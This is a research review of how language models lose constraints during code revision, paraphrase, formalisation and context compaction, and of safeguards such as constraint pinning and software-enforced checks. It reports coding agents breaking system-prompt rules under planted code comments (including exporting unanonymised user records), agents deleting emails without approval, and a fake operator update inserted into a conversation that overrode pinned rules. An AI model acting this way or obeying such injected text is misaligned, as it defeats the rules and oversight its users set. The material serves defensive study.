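Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of code in which neither automated tools nor expert reviewers had found a vulnerability. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times for each of four kinds of request, giving 400 versions. The researchers checked every version for vulnerabilities, but nobody corrected the code between rounds, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

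| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Shukla and colleagues report a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the code started with none, so the counts are easier to interpret. Requests for features produced the most vulnerabilities, while requests for efficiency produced the most critical ones. In one case, GPT-4o removed the bounds check from a memory function in the first round to make it faster. The model omitted this constraint even though the standard request for efficiency asked it to keep the same functionality. Many other vulnerabilities came from flaws in code that the model had added, rather than from lost constraints.

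A larger experiment with the same model had similar results. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 sequences of ten revisions with GPT-4o, and 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. When the requests were to strengthen security, the share was still 28.6%.

Three newer models did better, but on a narrower measure that counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. By that measure, 10.5% of sequences got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of these vulnerabilities hardly changed for any of the three models, because other sequences improved. The danger for someone using a recent model may therefore be smaller than the GPT-4o results suggest.

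However, automated scanners can miss the removal of a check. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks a model to "simplify the code", and the model deletes a function that validates user input. The scanner reports nothing because the remaining code matches no known vulnerability pattern. In another example, a request for better performance leads the model to replace specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards errors. Like a faithfulness score, the scanner examines only what the output contains, without a record of what it should contain.

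The researchers then tried rejecting any revision in which the scanner found a new problem. By the scanner's measure, no sequence got worse. But a separate model reviewing the code found that hidden security problems had increased in 20 of 96 sequences (20.8%), compared with 12 of 96 (12.5%) without the scanner. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to make riskier changes, though chance could explain the difference. Either way, the scanner didn't prevent the losses. When the system also listed the security checks in advance and rejected any revision that removed one, the share fell to 2.1%.

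### When a rule conflicts with another value

The competing goal can also come from the model's training or from the material it is working on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt, followed by twelve programming tasks. Some rules favoured efficiency, convenience or usefulness over security or privacy, and others did the reverse. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about legal compliance.

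Under one rule, the agent had to save time by relying on a cached login instead of checking the user's credentials again. When there were comments in favour of the extra check, GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it broke it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 did so in only one run. GPT-5 mini and Haiku were generally much more likely to break a rule in favour of security or privacy than to break one that protected them. Grok sometimes did the opposite. After comments emphasising the value of complete data, it exported user records without anonymising them, although its rule required anonymisation.

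This experiment isolates the effect of pressure better than most because it also tested each rule without the comments. When the comments argued for privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking a rule to export identifiable data to breaking it almost constantly. In other cases, violations also rose without the comments. Those may have been ordinary mistakes, since a second check for deliberate violations didn't confirm them.

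It is less clear whether the agents were wrong to break these rules. An employee who found a notice from the legal department forbidding the export of personal data might reasonably stop, even if told earlier to export it. But the agents could not tell whether the comments were genuine, and anyone who can edit the code can write one. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a security concern to make an agent disregard a legitimate rule. An agent that can't verify such a notice would be safer leaving the task unfinished and asking the user which instruction applies.

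## Do constraints hold when text is rephrased or put into another form?

Language models can reword a rule without changing its meaning, but hardly any studies have measured how often they succeed. Most measurements come from conversions into formal languages, where a program can check the result. Models often lose limits and exceptions in these conversions.

### Reworded prompts and rewritten rules

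Much research on rewording tests whether a model responds the same way to a text and a faithful paraphrase of it. This measures how the model reads, but whether it keeps a constraint in its own rewrite depends on how it writes. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* tested eight small open models on four versions of the same prompt. Each version asked for the topic of a news item in a strict format, with rules such as quoting exactly three phrases from the text. Qwen2.5-7B met all the rules in 50.3% of its answers to the original prompt, 0.7% of its answers to one paraphrase and 58.0% of its answers to another, although it usually chose the same topic across versions. Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 40% and 47% across all four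 versions.

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, ran a more controlled test with scheduling problems such as nurse rosters. A program wrote several versions of each problem from fixed templates, so the constraints stayed the same. Thirteen models then wrote schedules, and another program counted the broken constraints. Shuffling the constraints changed the violation rate by more than the noise level in five models, while paraphrasing them did so in only one, Llama 4 Maverick.

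Sharma and Sharma estimated the noise by comparing random versions of the same kind of change, so a result within the noise means only that going from the plain text to a paraphrase affected results no more than going from one paraphrase to another. It doesn't show that paraphrasing is harmless. When they combined shuffling, paraphrasing and new themes, the share of schedules that met every constraint fell from 26.1% to 21.5% on average. For GPT-5.5, the best model, it fell from 84.0% to 61.5%.

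A model that rewrites a policy may also reorder its rules. If compliance then drops, a tester could easily mistake an effect of the new order for an effect of the new wording. Retesting the rewritten rules in their original order would separate the two effects.

### What counts as a faithful rewrite?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, studied whether rewriting maths, logic and coding problems helps models to solve them. They set four conditions for a legitimate rewrite:

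1. It keeps the entities, quantities, units, relations and assumptions.
2. It doesn't drop, weaken, add or replace any constraint, and it keeps the same goal.
3. It has the same correct answers and asks for them in the same format.
4. It doesn't give away the answer or any step that requires solving the problem.

The second condition applies directly to policies and guidelines. It also rules out added constraints, so a rewrite that bans drug X without mentioning kidney function would fail. The third is harder to apply because a policy has no answer key, but a tester can use a set of cases instead. A faithful rewrite of the drug rule should lead to the same decision as the original for patients with an eGFR of 24, 30 and 45, with and without a specialist's approval.

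Zhang and colleagues checked their rewrites in three stages. A program looked for missing numbers and changed units, GPT-4o compared each rewrite with its original, and people checked a sample. Two annotators also independently judged 240 validated rewrites and agreed on 95.0% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.72).

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how many rewrites the annotators rejected. The agreement expected by chance is

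(0.95 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.82.

If each annotator rejects a share q of the rewrites, they agree by chance with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.82 when q is about 10%. So around one in ten rewrites seems to have broken at least one condition despite the earlier checks. For rewrites that turn the problem into a different kind of task, the same calculation gives about 22%. These figures include rewrites that broke any of the four conditions, so the share with a lost or altered constraint could be much lower.

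A faithful rewrite can still change how a model responds. In one experiment, GPT-4o selected which problems to rewrite and how, without evidence about what had worked before. Across eight models, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Some of that fall may come from unfaithful rewrites that the checks missed.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model tests whether one text implies another, so it can check a rewrite in both directions. The rewrite has added nothing if the source implies it, and has lost nothing if it implies the source.

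Suppose the source bans drug X below an eGFR of 30 and the rewrite bans it below 20. A checker that tests only whether the source entails the rewrite would pass this change, because every patient below 20 is also below 30. But the rewrite doesn't entail the source, because it no longer bans the drug for patients with an eGFR from 20 to 29.

With a permission, the directions are reversed. "Nurses may give drug X at 20 or above" entails "nurses may give drug X at 30 or above", but not the other way round. So if entailment fails in one direction, the rule has changed, but the tester can't tell whether it has become looser without knowing whether it is a ban or a permission.

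Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other, but the models used to check entailment make mistakes. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used one to compare Texas traffic and wildlife laws with reworded versions. The model tended to treat wordier versions as stricter, even when they were faithful to the original.

Strict entailment can also be the wrong standard for legal text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) re-examined a set of inferences from contracts and found that many legally sound ones depend on assumptions that aren't written in the contract. A strict entailment test would reject these inferences.

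The two-way test also fails short texts that rightly leave things out. A one-page patient leaflet based on a 20-page guideline can't entail the guideline's account of how the drug works, which patients don't need. The leaflet only has to entail each of the guideline's constraints. The guideline should still entail everything in the leaflet.

### Clipped wording

AI companies charge by the token, so some people ask models to write in a clipped "caveman" style to save money. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested this with eight models and 11,465 questions. In one condition, a program deleted words from the question. In the other, the model saw the full question but had to answer in the clipped style.

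The mildest filter removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs, including "must" and "may". The next one keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers. The researchers applied the filters to quiz questions, but this is roughly what they would do to a rule:

| Filter | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Nurses must not give drug X to adults with an eGFR below 30 unless a specialist approves |
| Mildest | Nurses not give drug X adults eGFR 30 specialist approves |
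| Nouns, verbs and numbers | Nurses give drug X adults eGFR 30 specialist approves |

The mildest filter deletes "below" and "unless", so the reader can't tell which side of 30 is dangerous or that the specialist's approval is an exception. The stricter filter also deletes "not", which turns the ban into an instruction.

When models wrote in the mild clipped style, their answers often stayed correct while the surrounding text changed. Across six of the models, 51.9% of all clipped answers were correct but failed the two-way entailment test against the same model's ordinary answer. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

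This doesn't show that half of the answers had lost something important, because a one-line answer can't entail a full paragraph of working even if it keeps everything the user needs. Adeyemi and colleagues tried to allow for this by cutting the ordinary answers to the same length, and the share rose to 80.4%. But a shortened answer may lack its conclusion, and that alone could cause a mismatch. They describe the result as a difference in surface text, not as proof of lost content. The questions also had short, fixed answers, so the experiment can't show how many constraints a clipped policy would lose.

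Deleting words from the question did more obvious harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.7 times as accurate when it wrote in the mild clipped style as when it read questions in that style. The deletions also raised the total cost by about 5%, because Sonnet wrote longer answers to the shortened questions. To get shorter text from a model, it is therefore better to leave the rules in the prompt intact and ask for a brief reply.

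### From prose to solver models and databases

A solver is a program that searches for an answer that satisfies a list of formal constraints. A user can describe a problem in prose and have a language model write the formal version. If the model leaves out a constraint, the solver still returns an answer, so the omission can go unnoticed.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) classifies these errors by comparing the answers allowed by the original and the formal version. The formal version is under-constrained if it allows answers the original forbids, and over-constrained if it forbids answers the original allows. An over-constrained version may produce a valid but inferior answer or none at all. A tester who checks only whether the solver's answer is valid would miss many over-constrained versions.

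Solvers tend to exploit a missing constraint if doing so improves the result. *OptArgus* (2026) gives a stock-planning example in which each period's stock must equal the previous period's stock plus deliveries minus demand. A language model may write this equation correctly in its mathematical description and then leave it out of the code. The solver can then meet demand with stock that nobody ordered, and reading only the description would not reveal the omission.

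Wrongly specified constraints are a common fault in model-written solver programs. In *FrontierOR* (2026), they made up 39.1% of the faults recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, more than any other category. For Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming faults were the largest category, at 32.0%. These are shares of all faults, so they don't show how often a program loses a constraint.

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, tested whether familiar wording helps. They took ten classic problems and Sudoku, moved each to a new setting, and asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write solver models. Claude 4 got all 11 originals right. The best score fell to 8 out of 11 in the new settings, and to 5 when misleading details were added. The scoring was lenient, since a solver model could count as correct with some constraints wrongly expressed if it was clearly an attempt at the right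 problem.

One problem required a factory to build a set number of each type of car. After the researchers changed the cars to knapsacks, all three models replaced the separate requirements with a single total. A factory could then meet the target by making only the easiest type. However, the new description asked for "a certain number of different knapsacks", which is ambiguous, so the researchers' rewording may have caused part of the loss.

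A test on database designs compares constraints with other content more clearly. In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti edited the designs, then had four models convert each one into a class diagram (a drawing of the same data as linked objects) and back. They tried ten kinds of edit on ten designs, which gave 40 attempts at each kind. The table shows how many attempts preserved the edit for five of those kinds.

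| Edit | After one conversion | After converting back |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an attribute | 38 | 37 |
| Rename a class | 36 | 35 |
| Rename an attribute | 23 | 20 |
| Restrict a field to a fixed list of values | 22 | 19 |
| Change how many items a link allows | 19 | 17 |

The edits in the last two rows most resemble constraints, and they had the lowest scores of the ten. In one case, the edited design allowed each record at most one value, but GPT-5's class diagram allowed any number. The models were given only one example of the conversion, so they may have lost kinds of limits that it didn't show. Renaming an attribute scored almost as low, which suggests that constraints aren't the only content that the models easily lose.

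### What can a round trip hide?

A round trip converts a text into another form and back, so that a tester can look for differences without having a correct answer to compare with. Amrollahi and colleagues applied this to 227 rules from Texas law:

1. A model translated the rule into a logical formula.
2. The model translated the formula back into English, without access to the original rule.
3. The model translated that English into a second formula.
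4. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

Before any repairs, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When a procedure located and corrected the faulty step, the best pass rate was 94.7%. The 26 rules that no repair method could fix in at least one setting often had exceptions or thresholds that depended on another condition. The model sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which reversed its meaning in the second formula. It also often dropped the condition that a threshold depended on.

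A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solver compares the two formulas with each other and not with the original rule. Suppose the first formula for the drug rule omits "unless a kidney specialist approves". The English version and the second formula then omit it too, so the two formulas match. If steps 2 and 3 are accurate, the test can't detect any error in step 1, the step the user cares about.

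Rules that passed still did better on a separate entailment check against the original wording. About 16% of them seemed to contradict the original or be unrelated to it, compared with 29% of the rules that failed. This may be because a rule that is hard to translate once is also hard to translate again.

Comparing the final text with the original catches more errors, but a second error can cancel the first. Dao and colleagues found cases of "self-healing", where the conversion back partly repaired a faulty class diagram. This helps a user who needs only the final version, but it hides the fault from anyone who will use the diagram. The risk is probably greater with well-known rules. A model that dropped metformin's eGFR limit of 30 when translating a leaflet might restore it from memory when translating it back. Dao and colleagues also found cases of "error masking", where the final version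 preserved the diagram's mistake but looked valid.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first weakness by comparing the back-translation with the original requirement. It deals with specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must do. A specification for sorting might require the output to be in increasing order but omit the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would meet that specification.

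In their tool, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement. When the translating model could see the requirement, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer mismatches. The model had probably described what the specification should have required instead of what it did require.

It is less clear that the back-translation itself finds more lost constraints. Across 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, the tool scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single judge that had the same guidance and read both texts directly. But most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The tool caught more mismatches in only one of the four languages, and in another it caught 88.4% of them, while the single judge caught 95.9%. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well without the back-translation.

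If a test gives only one verdict on the whole text of a long rule, the tester must also work out which part is missing. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead checks coverage clause by clause in both directions, which can show that an exception was lost but the threshold was kept.

### Plain-language law and translation

There is less direct evidence on ordinary rewriting. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) uses the term "legal gap" for the difference between what a simplified text leads a reader to believe and what a court would decide. It provides a set of French insurance sentences with human judgements of whether simplification kept their legal meaning, and a score trained to match those judgements. This gives a way to measure the problem, but the paper doesn't report separate survival rates for prohibitions, limits or exceptions.

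Governments have begun using AI to shorten their laws. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, report that one US state claimed to have eliminated a third of its code this way. They tested models on unemployment insurance law, using tables in which government lawyers compare the states on 101 points. Accuracy was far below what advocates of fully automatic simplification had promised. The models answered questions about existing laws, so the test measures whether they understand the rules, not whether their rewrites would preserve them.

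More is known about the effect of changing "must". *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models nearly always interpreted sentences with "must" or "have to" as obligations, even in everyday situations where no duty existed. When the researchers substituted words such as "recommend" or "suggest", the models were much less likely to see an obligation, even where one was clearly intended. A rewriter could therefore make the next model miss a duty by softening one word, or see a duty that doesn't exist by adding "must" for emphasis.

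How often models soften rules in the first place is less clear. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that model-written text uses fewer modal verbs of obligation overall than human writing. But the models in that comparison had no source text whose rules they had to keep. The comparison also can't show what happens to "may", which is a particular problem in translation because "may not" can mean either "is forbidden to" or "possibly does not".

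Researchers who study translation errors recognise these risks. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tests models as detectors of critical errors, including reversed negations, changed strength, and wrong or missing numbers and units. One of its prompts instructs the model to report no error if uncertain, which is a poor default for a safety rule because it lets doubtful cases through. In *TransLaw* (2025), professional translators assessed model translations of Hong Kong court judgments, but broad quality ratings like theirs can't show how many exceptions survived.

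### Repeated rewriting

Losses can accumulate when a model works on its own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that distortion depended on the intermediate languages. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the best of the 19 models tested had corrupted an average of 25% of the document. Corruption was worse with larger documents and longer jobs, and giving the models tools didn't help.

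If the loss were the same at every interaction, the share that survived each one would be

0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986.

The average loss is therefore only about 1.4% per interaction, which is easy to overlook. The errors were also sparse but severe, so many individual edits may have caused no damage. A tester who examined only one or two edits could find nothing wrong with a system that would later lose an important rule. It is safer to run the whole sequence and check the final document against the constraints in the original.

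## Which safeguards preserve constraints, and at what cost?

The most reliable way to preserve a rule's wording is to keep it out of the summary and copy it back unchanged afterwards. This takes few tokens, but something first has to recognise the rule, and a model can still break a rule it has just read. For some rules, software outside the model can block the forbidden action whatever the summary contains.

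### Asking the summariser to keep the rules

The simplest safeguard is an extra sentence in the summary prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on long chats, where Anthropic's default prompt had preserved hardly any rules. They added an instruction to preserve every lasting user constraint and state each one explicitly, with its conditions. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Compliance rose by 11 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

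The sentence adds very little to the prompt, so it is worth including, but more than 60% of the rules disappeared even in the better case. A stronger model doesn't fully solve this, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost about one rule in six per summary even though Salle and colleagues' prompt included a similar request.

### Copying the rules unchanged

Chen proposes Constraint Pinning, which takes the rules out of the summariser's hands:

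1. The software stores each rule in a separate buffer that compaction can't change.
2. After every compaction, it adds the stored rules to the new context, word for word.
3. It checks that the new context still implies each rule.

The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Violations after compaction fell from 30% to zero across the seven models. A larger experiment with five of the models also had no violations in 270 runs. By the rule of three, that result would put the true violation rate below about 1%, but the runs cover only nine tasks, so the upper bound for new tasks is higher.

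A pinned rule might also make an agent too cautious. Chen tested this on permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing someone inside the company or spending less than the limit. Agents completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the ordinary history, so pinning didn't seem to cause unnecessary refusals.

Two existing features did equally well in Chen's tests. One is the system message, which many programs don't compact. However, a user who states a rule halfway through a conversation usually can't put it there. The other is a compaction method that always keeps the oldest message, which worked because the rule was near the start.

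To set their upper bound, Wang and colleagues added each rule after the summary, which in effect tested pinning independently. Models complied in 93.5–99.7% of cases. This supports pinning but suggests that a forecast of zero violations is too optimistic.

Both experiments began with a known rule. In ordinary use, the software would also have to find the rules. Chen's method works only for rules it can quote, so it can't pin a limit that the user implied but never stated.

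### Finding the rules in a conversation

Wang and colleagues' extractor builds the list automatically. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads that message, the assistant's previous reply and the existing list. For each instruction, the model decides whether it would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, the extractor adds a one-sentence version to the list. After compaction, the software puts the list below the summary.

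| Material | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent histories | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research sessions | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Extraction is probably easier than summarising because the extractor reads one message at a time and has nothing else to preserve. It is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds in total for a 100,000-token chat and 0.03 seconds for a research session with a single user message.

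However, the test suits the extractor unusually well. The researchers wrote all 15 rules, and in the standard test, the phrase "For the rest of this session" introduces each one, which almost labels it as a rule to extract. The results don't cover the 126 natural rules from GitHub issues, whose wording is less convenient. Even with this help, the extractor missed 12% of the rules about actions, and 17% of them in chats. This category includes rules about waiting for approval, like Yue's.

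The retention figure also doesn't count ordinary requests that the extractor wrongly lists as rules. The prompt's instruction to discard anything uncertain is meant to prevent these errors. For safety rules, it would be better to keep doubtful cases, as Trukhina and Vashkelis advise.

The extractor is also limited to reading what the user writes. This stops a malicious web page from adding rules to the list, but it excludes any legitimate policy in a file.

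### Sorting content by type, then checking

TypeCompact, from *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, works on whole sets of instructions. A classifier first labels every line as a constraint, procedure, fact, preference or past event. The software copies constraints and procedures unchanged, compresses facts and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. A verifier then checks the result for each constraint. It restores any that are missing or, if there is no room, marks the output as unsafe.

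After five rounds of compaction, TypeCompact had kept 96% of the constraints, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But both figures count only the lines that the classifier had labelled as constraints. TypeCompact copies those lines by design, so the 96% mainly confirms that the copying works. If the classifier mislabels a rule as a preference and the rule then disappears, it doesn't count as lost.

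A rough correction is possible. In a separate test, the default classifier recognised 93% of safety rules. If 96% of those survive, the share of all rules that survive is

0.93 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Rules stated as facts are the hardest to recognise. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "must" or "never", but it rules out amoxicillin. The researchers wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to classify them. It recognised every rule in the other three forms but only 62% of those stated as facts. A search for typical patterns such as "never" found none of the rules stated as facts. This is a serious weakness in medicine, because about half of 564 safety sentences from US drug labels were stated as facts.

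The default classifier, SafetyMargin, therefore checks instead whether deleting a line could make some action unsafe. With this check, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 90% of the rules stated as facts, but 4 to 10 percentage points fewer of the other rules.

The researchers also tried TypeCompact on their 200 treatment decisions, which they had built from exam questions and official drug warnings.

| What the agent read | Safety information kept | Correct decisions |
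|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 96.5% |
| TypeCompact's version | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Only the first part of the text | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Sonnet's compressed version | 81.0% | 92.5% |

TypeCompact did better than Sonnet on both measures. But cutting off the end of the text did about as well as TypeCompact, so the test gives little evidence that sorting by type protected patients. Perhaps cutting off the end worked because the most important warnings tend to come first. TypeCompact lost the safety information in nine scenarios because the classifier failed to recognise it.

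The main drawback is that TypeCompact removes more facts to make room. When it halved a set of instructions, it kept about 50% of the facts, compared with 64–75% for three simple methods that ignore type. SafetyMargin also needs a model call of about 0.9 seconds for each line when the line is first stored. Compaction then takes almost no time, while Sonnet needed 74 seconds for each set.

The verifier's task is simple because TypeCompact copies the rules. It searches for a short form of each rule, made up of the negation and its object. If a model had rewritten the rule, "do not give drug X" could still match even if the eGFR limit had changed from 30 to 20. For rewritten text, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that a model check every stored rule against the summary, and that a fixed program then block or repair the summary if any rule is missing. Medical notes usually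 have no stored list to check against, and the fact-by-fact detectors tested on such notes missed most omissions.

### When the rules don't fit

Copying works only if there is room. TypeCompact's minimum safe budget is the space needed for everything it must not change:

minimum safe budget = tokens in all constraints + tokens in all procedures.

Suppose a ward agent's instructions total 1,000 tokens. Its 12 rules take 25 tokens each, or 300 in total, its procedures take 200, and facts, preferences and past events take the remaining 500. The minimum safe budget covers the rules and procedures, so it is 300 + 200 = 500 tokens.

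| Budget | Room for everything else | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 200 | The software shrinks 500 tokens of other material to 200 |
| 500 | 0 | The rules and procedures only just fit |
| 400 | None | The software marks the output as unsafe |

The rules alone would fit within a budget of 400. A hospital might reasonably prefer to shorten the procedures, but TypeCompact protects them as strictly as the rules. Another option is to split the material into parts, each with a copy of every rule that applies to it. In tests, this increased the number of tokens by 14.5% on average and 219% in the worst case.

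The warning is essential because without it a system can continue with an incomplete set of rules. In the few sets of instructions where constraints and procedures took up more than 40% of the text, TypeCompact marked 28% of the outputs as unsafe. Without the verifier, the same material seemed to keep every constraint but had lost 57% of them on average.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, found the same problem with pinning. In 25 of 48 deliberately overloaded cases, the software pinned as many rules as it could and carried on without the rest. Checking beforehand whether all the rules would fit prevented this in all 25 cases, but only by stopping the agent. Stopping is usually better for an agent that can delete files or order drugs, but someone then has to make room or shorten the rules.

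### When the rules change

A safeguard that never loses a rule may keep it after it stops applying. An instruction such as "hold metformin until the repeat kidney test" should come off the list once the result is satisfactory. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing rules. If a user asks to see every email draft and later says this is no longer necessary, the list might contain both instructions or only the outdated one.

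*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that tested agent memory after earlier facts had reversed. A memory that only added entries gave worse results than no memory at all, while one that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. The study concerned facts rather than rules, but an outdated rule could mislead an agent in the same way.

Allowing removal creates a different risk, because the software has to verify who is removing the rule. Chen inserted a fake operator update into the recent conversation, stating that it replaced the pinned rules. Agents then broke the pinned rule in 17% of 60 runs. After Chen added a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule, they still broke it in 10%, a difference of about four runs that could be due to chance. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a channel outside the conversation. One example would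 be a settings page that only the user can edit.

### Who has tested these safeguards?

The teams that designed Constraint Pinning, the extractor and TypeCompact also built most of the tests for them. Pinning has the best outside support, which comes from Wang and colleagues' upper bound. No other team has reported results for the extractor or TypeCompact in the studies covered here. TypeCompact had some testing on existing benchmarks for customer-service agents. On airline tasks, agents succeeded 34.2% of the time with the full policy, 26.5% with TypeCompact's version and 15.4% with roughly the first half of the policy. These completion rates don't show how many rules the agents obeyed.

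A test can also be unable to show that a safeguard helps. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents proposed no unsafe action in 90 runs, even though rules were missing or damaged in the cases that mattered. Restoring those rules therefore couldn't have reduced the number of unsafe proposals.

All these safeguards are for agent histories and instructions, and none of these studies tested them on guidelines summarised for doctors or on plain-English leaflets. Copying a contraindication word for word into a summary should preserve it, but a patient may not understand the original wording.

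### Why a preserved rule is not enough

Pinning can do little more than repeat the user's rule after compaction, and even with that repetition, 13 of the 100 sessions in the inbox experiment had unapproved deletions. The benefit was also limited in DriftBench, where going back over the brief helped some models but made almost no difference to others.

The length of the task may explain why this result is so much worse than Chen's. Chen's agents received one tempting request and made one tool call, while an inbox agent could take hundreds of steps. If an agent deleted something without approval in one step out of 1,000, the chance of at least one deletion in a session of 140 steps would be

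1 − 0.999^140 ≈ 13%.

These numbers are invented, but even a very small chance of breaking a rule can become substantial over a long session.

The delete tool in the experiment had no built-in approval step, so the agent's compliance was the only protection. If the tool had refused to run until the user pressed a button, none of the 13 sessions would have ended in a deletion, because the scripted user never approved one. The software has to get the approval directly from the user, because a check that accepted text from the conversation might have let through the agent that wrote its own approval.

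Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many rules ordinary software could enforce. They took the written policies for three kinds of agent and looked for a fixed check to enforce each rule, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it.

| Agent | Rules considered | Enforceable by software |
|---|---|---|
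| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20–78% of tasks. The checks eliminated many of these violations without reducing the share of tasks completed, possibly because a blocked agent gets an error message and can try something else. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the share of customer-service runs in which agents broke rules from 52% to 20%.

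The researchers themselves decided which rules were enforceable, and language models wrote the medical policy, so the share could be quite different for a real hospital. Few developers seem to use such checks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

An approval step also controls only the methods it covers, and an agent that can run any command on a computer, as OpenClaw can, may have several ways to delete an email. Hong and colleagues therefore expect enforcement to work best for agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools.

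### Rules that software can't enforce

Enforcing a written rule means translating it into code, and that translation, like any other rewrite, can lose a limit or an exception. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do the translation. Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand for 23 of the 88 rules in the medical policy, and the system covers more. A separate program rejects code that has invalid syntax, contains conflicting rules or can never have an effect.

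Those tests can't establish that the code matches the original. They would accept a ban on drug X below an eGFR of 20 even if the guideline's limit is 30, because the code is valid, conflicts with nothing and blocks some orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the written and coded rules should allow the same actions in every situation, but nobody can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. Trying the code on patients just above and below the limit would at least catch this mistake.

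Other rules can't be translated exactly into software. Hong and colleagues found four kinds: rules about tone, bans on unsupported statements, some fixed sequences of steps, and rules that need common sense. One example is a rule that an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could block payments until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block payment to a customer who asks for "some money back".

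Much clinical advice calls for judgement that software can't check. Prescribing software can reject metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 24, but it can't tell whether a doctor has properly weighed the benefits and risks for a patient whose eGFR has fallen to 40, as The Medical Letter recommends. It could require the doctor to tick a box, but that wouldn't show that the doctor had weighed anything. When a model advises a patient or summarises a guideline, there may be no prescription to block, so the warning has to be in the text and the reader has to act on it.
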